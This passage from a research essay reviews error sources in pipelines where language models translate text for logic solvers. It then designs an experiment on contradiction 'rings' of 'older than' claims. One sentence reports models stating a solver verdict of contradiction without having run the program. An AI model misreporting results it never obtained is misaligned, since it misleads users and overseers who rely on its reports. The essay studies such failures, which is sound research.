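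Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide such systems into three stages:

1. The model translates the text into formulas.
2. The solver decides whether they are consistent and can supply a proof that another program checks.
3. The model reports the result in ordinary language.

Only the second stage comes with a guarantee. Huang and Deng cite an early test in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 mathematical statements perfectly. They also report that rewording a statement without changing its meaning can change whether its translation is valid.

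*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that don't run, which are easy to notice, from those that run but mean the wrong thing. In tests on legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found errors in about 25.5% of the solver programs that Claude wrote, mostly mismatched data types. It also found cases where models reported a contradiction as the solver's verdict without running the program, when the real verdict was neutral. But using the solver also revealed implicit constraints that models missed when they reasoned in words.

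A translation that runs can still make a wrong step look correct or a correct step look wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) warns of the second error. For example, a proof may consider the case x > 4 and then the case x ≤ 4. A translation that asserts both at once creates a contradiction that the proof doesn't contain.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) looks for faulty translations by testing whether the translated premises imply "false". This works if the original premises are known to be consistent. We can't assume that when checking a text for consistency, so when the solver finds a contradiction, someone still has to find out whether it came from the text or the translation. A minimal contradictory set makes this easier, because a person only has to compare those few claims with the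 original sentences.

### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies independently varies the size of the contradiction, the number of claims, the number of layers and the amount of written reasoning. An experiment with "older than" claims could do so:

1. **Contradiction size.** Hide a ring of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 claims in each text.
2. **Number of claims.** Use texts of 128, 256 and 1,024 claims for every ring size. The other claims form chains of many lengths but no rings.
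3. **Layers.** Train transformers with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting their width so that all have about the same number of weights.
4. **Written reasoning.** Allow no intermediate tokens, then increasing numbers of them. As a control, give other models the same number of filler tokens, which add width but no depth.

Each contradictory text needs a consistent partner that a model can't tell apart from it by using shortcuts. Suppose a text says that Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cy, Cy is older than Ana, and Di is older than Ed. The first three claims contradict each other. Replacing the last two claims with "Cy is older than Ed" and "Di is older than Ana" removes the contradiction and gives a single order from oldest to youngest: Di, Ana, Ben, Cy, Ed. Each person still appears equally often as the older and as the younger, so counting names doesn't help. As in the paired test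 of random claims described earlier, a model should get credit only if it judges both texts correctly.

The training should also vary. One group of models would train on rings of a single size, and another would start with small rings and move on to larger ones. Further versions would use harder wording, or have the model repeat the claims and continue writing without any request to check them. The possible causes predict different results:

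| Main cause of errors | Expected pattern | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Accuracy drops beyond a certain ring size, which grows with the number of layers | Written reasoning, but not filler tokens |
| Too little width | Accuracy drops as the text gets longer, even for small rings | Filler tokens or wider vectors |
| Training misses the method | Accuracy drops at the same ring size however many layers there are | Training on small rings first |
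| Misread claims | Errors occur even with rings of two and depend on the wording | Symbols such as "A > B" |
| No check without a request | Errors occur mainly when nobody asks about consistency | A request to check |
| Random sampling | Errors change from run to run | A majority vote over several runs |

Several causes may operate at once, so the factors have to vary independently. The results for different depths could also show which method a model has learned. If the ring size doubles, a model that follows one claim per layer would need about twice as many layers, while one that has learned the doubling method would need only a few more.
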